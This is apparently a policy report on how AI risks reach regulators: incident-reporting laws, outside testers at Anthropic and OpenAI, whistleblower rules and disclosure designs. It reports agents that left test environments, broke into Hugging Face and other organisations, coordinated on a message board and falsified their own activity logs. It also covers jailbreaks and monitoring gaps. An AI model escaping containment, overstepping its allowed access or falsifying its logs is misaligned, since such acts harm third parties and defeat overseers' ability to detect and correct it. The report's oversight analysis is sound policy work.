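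The panel is also less independent of the Commission than of developers. The Commission appoints its members and can dismiss them. The AI Office helps run the panel's secretariat, controls its access to documents and decides how to respond to its alerts. This would matter most if an alert implied that the AI Office had missed something, for instance by accepting a developer's risk assessment that turned out to be wrong.

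A majority vote makes more sense for a decision that could harm a developer than for a request to investigate. An alert is closer to a request, because the Commission must still investigate before it can justify severe measures, and developers have a right to respond. The regulation already lets 20 members ask for a developer's documents. If 20 members could also require the AI Office to test a model, a mistaken alert would take up some of the evaluators' time. Recommending restrictions on the model could still require a majority.

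## Incident reports that AI developers must file

Some laws require AI developers to report incidents themselves, whereas the EU's scientific panel can choose whether to warn the AI Office about a dangerous model. California's SB 53 has required these reports since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will require them from 1 January 2027. In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk must track and report serious incidents, according to Wilson Sonsini. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, sets deadlines for reporting them.

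These rules had an early test in the summer of 2026, when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left test environments and broke into other organisations' systems.

### What the rules require

The California entries in the table come from the enacted law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). New York's deadline, recipient and penalties come from the announcement Governor Kathy Hochul's office made when she signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The EU deadlines come from the version of the code that the Commission published in July 2025.

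| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Four types of incident, three of which require death, injury or mass damage | The same four types | Serious harm to people, property, the environment, infrastructure or fundamental rights, and serious cybersecurity breaches |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident occurred | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
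| Time limit | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 | A yearly report by the new office | No routine publication |
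| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act |

California's definition is narrow. A developer must report a loss of control, theft of a model's weights or tampering with them only if it causes death or injury. If someone stole the weights of a leading model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report it. Under the EU code, the same theft would count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer should report within five days.

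Another type of reportable incident in California is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single event. Only the remaining type, deception of the developer, can apply before anyone is harmed. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to the bill limited some types of incident to those causing actual harm and cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

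California requires every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to report incidents, but its law allows fines only for those with annual revenue above $500 million. For a company just over that threshold, the maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU's maximum for the same company would be roughly 15 times as much.

When a reporting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. Suppose an agent breaks into another company's computers on 1 June, and the developer's staff notice strange activity on 8 June and confirm the cause on 15 June. New York would require a report by 18 June. California would require one by 23 June if noticing the activity counts as discovering the incident, or by 30 June if only confirmation does. The EU code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches would make the report due by 20 June. In each case, a slow investigation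 can delay the report, and the reporting period never starts if the staff don't notice anything.

A Californian report can be very short. It must give the date, a plain description of the incident and the reasons it qualifies, and say whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer may add to the report later but does not have to. The EU code requires more, including the chain of events and an analysis of the cause, and the developer must file further reports until it has resolved the incident.

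### California's route for the public

The Office of Emergency Services runs one confidential portal where both developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Nobody needs accreditation to use it, so it is one of the few official ways for any outsider to send a government a report about an advanced AI model.

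Under the law, however, the office "shall" review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. It doesn't have to acknowledge or reply to a report from the public, or decide anything about it by a set date.

Outsiders would also find it hard to supply the required information. They have to explain why an event meets the legal definition, which may depend on whether a model deceived its developer, and say whether the event involved internal use. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, it did not publicly identify the developer. OpenAI did so five days later. If Hugging Face had written to the state on the first day, it could have described the attack in detail but probably could not have said whether it involved internal use.

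The public route covers jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities only after they lead to one of the four types of incident, so Barton-Cooper's report to xAI would not have qualified.

The office can pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. The law gives the office no power of its own to demand more information or make a developer change a model. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, says it is unclear what consequences the reports will have.

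It is also unclear how much anyone has used the portal. The office does not appear to have published any figures, and its first yearly report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. At a hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Individual reports are exempt from public records requests. Legislators and the governor may see them, but CalMatters (2025) notes that the versions they receive may leave out what companies call trade secrets.

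The yearly report will cover only incidents that the office has reviewed, so public reports that nobody opened will not appear in it. If the total is zero, readers will not know whether there were no serious incidents, whether developers did not report them, or whether everything that happened fell below the threshold. The office could make the figures more useful by also publishing how many reports it received from the public and how many of those it reviewed.

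### Who disclosed what in 2026

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the incident publicly. It described more than 17,000 automated actions in a matter of hours, KQED reported. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, including one it had not yet released. Common Dreams quoted OpenAI as calling the event "an unprecedented cyber incident".

On 31 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, according to Fortune (2026). Meta disclosed a similar case soon afterwards. The Next Web reports that these cases, like the Hugging Face breach, did not trigger California's law.

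Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that OpenAI's incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a reasonable aim, since an office that received reports of every minor breach could overlook a serious one. But OpenAI itself considered this incident unprecedented.

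Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* why the law probably didn't apply. Nobody died or was injured, so the incident could only have qualified under the deception category. That category requires a model to use deceptive techniques against its developer, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. They thought the incident arguably met the testing condition, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills, not to see whether the models would attack a real company. They were less sure it met the deception condition, and they doubted that one breach with limited damage showed a large enough increase in risk.

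Stronger evidence of deception came in late August, more than two weeks after the state had given its view, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the incident. According to Mission Local, they found that some agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. This makes it harder to argue that the agents were simply using every available means to finish a task. The condition about catastrophic risk could still have ruled out a report, but the sequence shows a flaw in the definition. A developer may need weeks of investigation to find out whether an incident is reportable, even though a report is meant to tell the government that something needs investigating.

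State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. Wiener was running for Congress when he said this and has an interest in showing that he was right. But SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits of the leading developers, which would at least have given someone outside OpenAI a regular reason to examine its controls.

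California can still investigate an event that the law doesn't require a developer to report, if the state learns of it elsewhere. Attorney General Rob Bonta has opened an investigation into the OpenAI incident, Mission Local reports.

### The European Commission's response

The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, two days before it gained its enforcement powers, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By 26 August, it had taken its first formal step, sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

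OpenAI and Anthropic also voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office considered them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission also wanted more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU.

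A formal request from the EU AI Office gives a company more reason to answer fully. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that developers can be fined for not responding or for giving incomplete or misleading information. California's emergency office has no comparable power under SB 53.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

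The companies may have a legal defence, because the AI Act exempts research activities and both sets of incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act extends that far. If the exemption covers tests that affect an outside company, developers could use it to contest reporting duties as well as fines, even though they often test their most capable models with fewer safeguards than the public versions have.

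### What developers may not report

A capability can be dangerous long before it causes an incident. In August OpenAI said an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold in the company's safety rules and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. The company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026). Governments and companies that run important computer systems would want to know this early, but the finding did not fit any of California's four types of incident.

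SB 53 partly covers this gap by separately requiring large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries could describe a model like Astra before its release, but only if the developer has assessed it. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has less reason to assess risks thoroughly if doing so creates something to report and the law sets no minimum standard. They want developers to report unexpected findings, signs of advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and cyberattacks, and failures of safety or security, even if no one has been harmed.

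A developer also cannot report an incident it has not noticed. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the July intrusion before OpenAI knew of it. Reuters, not OpenAI, made public an earlier incident in May, in which agents took over a German website. It is still uncertain how much OpenAI knew at the time. The company has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, but the outside investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI had responded properly to what it knew.

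That leaves two possible explanations for the lack of an earlier warning. OpenAI's monitoring may have produced signals that nobody understood, or staff may have understood them and judged them unimportant. Better monitoring would help in the first case, but in the second it would help only if someone outside the company could question the staff's judgement.

A developer can honestly judge an incident to be minor, and it may be right, as Anthropic probably was about Amazon's finding on Fable 5. But terms such as "deceptive techniques" and "materially increased" leave developers a lot of room for interpretation. Under SB 53, a company that decides an event falls below the threshold sends nothing to the state, so no official sees the decision or can disagree with it. To impose a penalty, the attorney general would have to learn of the event, sue, and show that the company should have reported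 it. The company can weigh a fine of at most $1 million against the investigations and bad publicity that a report might bring.

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all published incidents that California's law did not require them to report, which is evidence against assuming that developers disclose only what they must. OpenAI has also asked the state to strengthen the law. Arnold and Llerena point out that under a voluntary system, a company that discloses incidents attracts more scrutiny than one that stays silent. A company that wants to be open therefore has a commercial reason to support a rule that also binds its competitors. But OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach only after the victim had published, so that case does not show whether OpenAI would have disclosed it if the victim had noticed nothing.

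On 18 November, California published recommendations, which are not yet law, to expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state has also passed laws on independent organisations that assess AI systems and on a register of AI auditors. Auditors could check a developer's list of minor incidents if the rules gave them access to it.

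A wider duty would produce more reports, which someone would have to sort. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) lists the triage of incident information among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. To limit the burden, Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring only a simple notice while the developer is still dealing with an event, and the details later. Developers could report less urgent events periodically, and combine or anonymise them, so that a company would not suffer for looking carefully for incidents.

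### The developer has the logs

The best argument for relying on developers is that they have information nobody else can get. Hugging Face could see what happened on its own computers, but only OpenAI had the records showing which models were involved, what instructions they had received and which safeguards staff had switched off for the test. Arnold and Llerena list questions still open in late July, such as how secure the test environment was, how long the company took to notice the breach, and whether it had seen earlier warning signs. An outsider could hardly answer any of these from public evidence.

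Even the independent investigation depended on OpenAI's records. METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and that 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They could not have counted these agents by examining the damage from outside. An accredited reporter without access to such records might wrongly blame a model, or mistake a human attacker using an AI tool for an agent acting alone. A false public accusation could seriously harm a developer.

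This is a good reason to require reports from developers, but a weaker reason to make them the only source. Logs help an investigator once somebody knows where to look. In July the victim knew, and in the case of the German website a news agency did. Logs are also not enough to determine how serious an event was, because that depends partly on how it affected the victim, who may understand this better than the developer does.

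An outside report could therefore start an inquiry that the developer's records would help complete. In California, this would require the emergency office to review credible reports from the public, and the state would need a way to make the developer keep the relevant logs and answer questions about them. The reporter would only need to provide a time, a description and any traces of the event, and would not have to prove which legal category it belonged to.

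## Outside testers and staff who report on developers

Most outsiders cannot see a developer's logs, but developers let selected testers work inside the company, and employees see internal results as part of their jobs. In Britain, a new law could let approved organisations run tests that would otherwise be a crime. All these reporters need permission, and whoever gives it may be able to withdraw it or restrict what the reporters publish.

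### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The nonprofit METR has reviewed several of the reports in which Anthropic assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a long section on misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in a safety classifier.

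On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check its reasoning but not look for problems that Anthropic had left out. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

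The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have overestimated the monitoring without being able to tell.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments. Anthropic deserves credit for letting such criticism appear, but a reviewer may write more cautiously for a company that holds a veto, even if the company never uses it.

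METR had given a similarly mixed verdict in May on Anthropic's previous report, which rated the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research as very low. METR (2026) criticised the size and wording of a staff survey Anthropic relied on, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

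METR got far more access for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

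This access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports. The public version put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two but added that it "seems plausible" the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

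In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check it for themselves. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

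Anthropic redacted nothing when METR had read a single report, but it redacted most of the best evidence when METR had spent eleven weeks inside the company. This is partly because of the subject, since details about research speed are commercially valuable. But unlike a tester who relies on public information, one with inside access sees confidential material and needs the company's agreement to publish much of what makes the access worthwhile.

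Preparing to share information with an outsider can also uncover problems before the outsider reads anything. Anthropic found the three break-ins it disclosed in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of test runs). While collecting transcripts for METR in August, it found a set the search had missed, which led it to a fourth incident, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Anthropic might have discovered the fourth incident anyway, but METR's involvement gave it a reason to go back to the records.

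### How independent METR is

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out what the company looks for in outside testers, including expertise and independence (for example, holding no equity in the company). Anthropic was also in early discussions with Hugging Face, the victim of OpenAI's agents, about becoming a tester.

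Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared outside testers such as METR to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties that close would probably have to decline the audit.

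METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence, which suggests that these ties have not made METR uncritical. But a company can accept such criticism more easily than a finding that it should withdraw a model. METR agreed each time that the risk was low or very low, so these reviews do not show what Anthropic would do if METR disagreed.

As a partial remedy, Cotra (2026) suggests in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that testers publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that other scientists could then judge the quality of an investigation, and companies would find it harder to get away with choosing friendly testers. Cotra accepts that trade secrets make complete openness impossible, and the November redactions were extensive. A regulator could still read the redacted evidence in confidence if the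 tester's contract allowed it to be sent. Amodei listed reporting incidents among the tasks of embedded testers, but the passage Gyges quotes does not say who would receive those reports.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Testers inside a company also depend on its staff, who know which records exist and what they mean. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, which raised the question of what staff may tell an outside tester.

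The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October and later named the three as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI told the newspaper that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The first reports said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, but did not name it.

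Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that both sides had made public statements by 9 October. OpenAI wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak wrote that he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He added that talking to METR was his job and that he had received no further details. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing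 material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. Chan's report does not separately explain Wang's dismissal.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher whose job is to talk to METR can still send it something that company rules protect, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people whose work has become inconvenient. To judge them, an outsider would need to know what information the researchers shared, whether OpenAI's agreement with METR covered it, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches. OpenAI does not appear to have published these details. It may have a good reason, since describing the information could reveal it, but outsiders cannot check its account without them.

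The researchers fear that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals has discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. If staff cannot tell which conversations with a tester are allowed, they are safest saying as little as possible, and the tester may never learn what to ask for. A written list of what staff may share, agreed before an investigation starts, would protect them and make a genuine breach easier to prove.

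Three weeks after the first report, the two sides still disagreed about whether the outside contact had been part of the researchers' jobs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). There is no public sign that an independent body has examined the case or that OpenAI has changed its decision.

### The terms for OpenAI's outside testers

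The researchers had urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

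The four organisations have different tasks. METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Transluce will spend six weeks examining whether OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

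Apollo has published the clearest account of what it may disclose. It has six people working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developer's control and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

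Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if it found the gap in the logs or OpenAI confirmed it. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing one person's mistaken claim as fact, but it also lets OpenAI block publication of information that only its employees have, by declining to confirm it.

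If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe such limits essential to the agreement. Readers would then at least know that evidence was missing, which they would not know if OpenAI could secretly veto a report.

Apollo has already used this right. By 4 December it had said publicly that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The restrictions could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Even if a company redacts nothing, it can therefore prevent a damaging finding by withholding the evidence a tester would need to reach it.

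Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because it is voluntary and the partners are credible, but he considers it weaker than what Altman promised. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

### What whistleblower law covers

Employees can sometimes take concerns to a public authority instead of an outside tester. California's SB 53 protects some employees who do this, and the European AI Office opened an online tool for whistleblowers in November 2025. EU rules against retaliation have covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

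| | California SB 53 | EU tool and whistleblower rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A suspected breach of the AI Act by the developer of a general-purpose model |
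| Who receives it | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over the employee or the issue | The AI Office |
| Anonymity | Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel | The tool accepts anonymous reports |
| Follow-up | Monthly updates from the developer on an internal report | Updates and questions through the tool |

SB 53 also bans contracts that stop these employees from making protected reports. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This helps because employees can rarely see their employer's internal discussions about them.

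California's protection has large gaps. It does not cover contractors, although outside testers may know as much about a model's weaknesses as the company's own safety team. It may also exclude an engineer in another department, though California's general whistleblower law can protect any employee who reports lawbreaking to the government. Many serious jailbreaks would not meet the protection's high threshold for a catastrophic risk.

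SB 53's list of recipients does not include METR either. If the three OpenAI researchers told METR about a catastrophic risk, the law would probably not protect them for doing so. They would have a stronger case if they had raised the same danger with a manager and could show that this contributed to their dismissal. The list also omits the Office of Emergency Services, so an employee who used its incident portal would have to rely on the general law for protection from retaliation.

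The European rules cover more kinds of worker, but the reporting tool is for breaches of the AI Act. A hazardous capability may need urgent attention even if the developer has complied with every duty, and the Act may not cover testing before release. Enforcement against retaliation also depends on each EU member state's law. An employee in San Francisco could send a confidential report to the AI Office but would probably struggle to use European law to get their job back if fired for it.

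Anonymity is also hard to maintain. If only five people have seen a test result, a report that describes it in detail may reveal who wrote it, whatever encryption the tool uses. Leaving out the details protects the reporter but makes the report harder to verify. An accredited outside organisation could help by combining information from several sources, but SB 53 would not protect an employee for talking to it.

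### Authorised testing in Britain

Some tests are illegal even with the developer's permission. In Britain it is a crime to create or possess sexual images of children, including those made with AI. Developers could be criminally liable for producing such images even to test a model's safeguards, according to PublicTechnology (2025). A government memorandum on the UK Parliament's website argues that developers therefore cannot tell when their safeguards fail or whether a fix has worked.

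The British government has proposed a legal defence for authorised testers. Its original proposal covered only investigations of image generators made for child abuse material. In November 2025 it introduced a broader version, which also covers tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent (Hanson (2025), *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). The broader version lets testers examine ordinary models that could produce illegal images, as well as tools built for that purpose.

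The defence became part of the Crime and Policing Act, which received royal assent on 29 April 2026, but the Act does not by itself authorise anyone to test. It lets ministers make regulations that would set out who may test and on what conditions. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and reports child abuse images, as possible testers.

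Only some provisions of the Act came into force on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). It is unclear whether ministers have since made the testing regulations or authorised any organisation. Testing may therefore not yet be legal, even though the Act has passed.

The Act also creates a separate offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator designed for child abuse material, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The August 2026 text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* listed this offence as not yet in force. There are defences for some people, including those preventing or investigating crime and those working for Ofcom, the online safety regulator. These defences apply only to the new offence, so they would not protect a tester charged with possessing the images themselves.

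British authorisation would give testers a defence against prosecution but, unlike trusted flagger status, would not give their reports priority. It would not require a developer to reply, repair the model or explain a refusal. A charity that found a serious failure would still need a separate way to report it to the developer or a regulator.

Ministers grant the permission, so a developer cannot cancel it after an unwelcome finding. The developer could still close the tester's account unless another rule or a safe harbour agreement prevented that. An authorised charity using the public version of a model would also lack the internal records that METR and Apollo can examine, so it could show that the model produces illegal images but not how long the developer had known.

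## Designing a channel for AI models, and how it could fail

Every arrangement that regulators, companies and researchers have tried so far lacks some part of a working channel, though not always the same part.

| Case | Who chooses the reporters | Scope | Recipient | Deadline | Duty to reply | Appeal | Publication | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU trusted flaggers | National regulator | Illegal content | Platform | "Without undue delay" | A decision | Internal complaint, then an outside body | Yearly reports | None from the Act |
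| Removal laws in the EU, Germany and the US | Nobody; authorities or complainants start the clock | Terrorist content, criminal posts, intimate images | Platform or host | One hour to seven days | Removal, or in Germany a reasoned decision | In the EU, only after complying | Regular reports in the EU and Germany | Authorities or complainants |
| Software flaw disclosure | Nobody; anyone may report | Security flaws | Maker or coordinator | Often 90 days, set by the reporter | By custom | None, but the reporter can publish | After the fix or the deadline | Reporters, sometimes rewards |
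| AI developers' reward programmes | Developer, or open to all | Some jailbreaks | Developer | Set by the developer | Set by the developer | Rarely any | Often barred | Developer |
| The Fable 5 report | Nobody | One jailbreak | Anthropic, then US officials | 90 minutes, by Anthropic's account | None | None | Statements and press reports | Amazon |
| EU expert alerts | European Commission | Risks from general-purpose models | AI Office | Two weeks to decide whether to act | No reasons needed for closing an alert | None | Not required | Pay only for tasks the AI Office requests |
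| California incident reports | Nobody; developers must report, the public may | Four types of incident | State emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours | None | None | Yearly totals | Developers |
| Testers inside AI companies | Developer | Set by contract | Developer, then the public | Set by contract | Set by contract | Some may disclose limits on their work | After redaction | Varies |

Deadlines get longer as the recipient has more to do. A host has an hour to obey an EU order, social networks in Germany usually had a week to judge a doubtful post, and software makers often get 90 days because they have to write a fix.

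A public body chooses the reporters in only two cases, the trusted flaggers and the EU's expert panel. Where developers choose the testers, they also have a say in what the testers publish. Few recipients owe the reporter an explanation, and hardly anyone pays reporters for their time. No arrangement is designed to send the same report to the company and the regulator at once. Amazon's finding reached both only because its chief executive mentioned it on a call about something else.

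### Why danger is harder to judge than illegality

A platform that receives a notice can read the post and see which law the flagger says it breaks. A court can eventually settle the hard cases, and the answer will usually be the same a year later.

Whether a model's behaviour is dangerous can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to refuse to find software vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, but it does not want to block all vulnerability finding, because defenders need it. Once a competitor releases a better model, some behaviour that used to be dangerous no longer gives attackers anything new.

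The answer also depends on who is asking. Anthropic's list of high-risk uses includes writing exploits and testing the control systems of industrial plants. Criminals do these things, but so do security professionals hired to do them. The model's output may be identical in both cases, and neither the model nor an outside reporter can easily check who has permission.

People who agree on the facts may still rate the danger differently. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed said current definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. One official might call a capability "high" risk if it could cause ten deaths, while another might require a thousand.

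Finally, checking can be illegal or dangerous. Someone who gets a model to reveal nuclear secrets may commit a crime under US law by receiving the answer, and only a laboratory can confirm whether a pathogen designed by a model would work.

A channel should therefore not require reporters to prove that a model is dangerous. It can ask narrower questions: whether the behaviour occurs, how often, what it adds to existing tools, and whether the developer can stop it. A reporter can answer the first two, but answering the third requires access to many models. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed a separate process for deciding which reported flaws are valid, so that neither the reporter nor the developer makes the final decision.

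### The 2024 proposal for dual-use capabilities

O'Brien and colleagues published the nearest earlier design in 2024. It has three roles. Finders, who may be developers, contracted testers, independent researchers or government evaluators, discover a dangerous capability. A coordinator, preferably a US government office, receives their reports, sorts them and passes them on to defenders, who act on them. Defenders include government agencies, AI companies and businesses such as DNA manufacturers, which can refuse a suspicious order.

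In one of the paper's two invented scenarios, a developer finds partway through training that its model can hack into critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. CISA confirms the result, and the government and the developer use the model to find and repair security weaknesses. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little. The benefit comes from having time to make these repairs, since nobody has "fixed" the model.

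The paper estimates that the coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. It predicts that most reports would come from the five to ten companies with the most advanced models. A footnote suggests giving reliable reporters an electronic signature that would mark their reports as high priority, which is close to a trusted reporter scheme. But the paper doesn't specify who would qualify for a signature or how a reporter could lose one.

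Congress does not appear to have created the coordinator. The plan built on President Biden's executive order, which required developers to report some test results to the Commerce Department, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Trump's June 2026 order relies on a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models, as Coleman (2026) explains in *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*.

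Parts of the idea have reappeared separately. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that shares information about software flaws found by AI and helps to get them patched (Hale, 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*). It does not cover dangerous behaviour in the models themselves. Experts quoted in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first. CISA, which O'Brien and colleagues had wanted to lead on cyber threats, was absent from the White House's AI task force in October, according to Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026).

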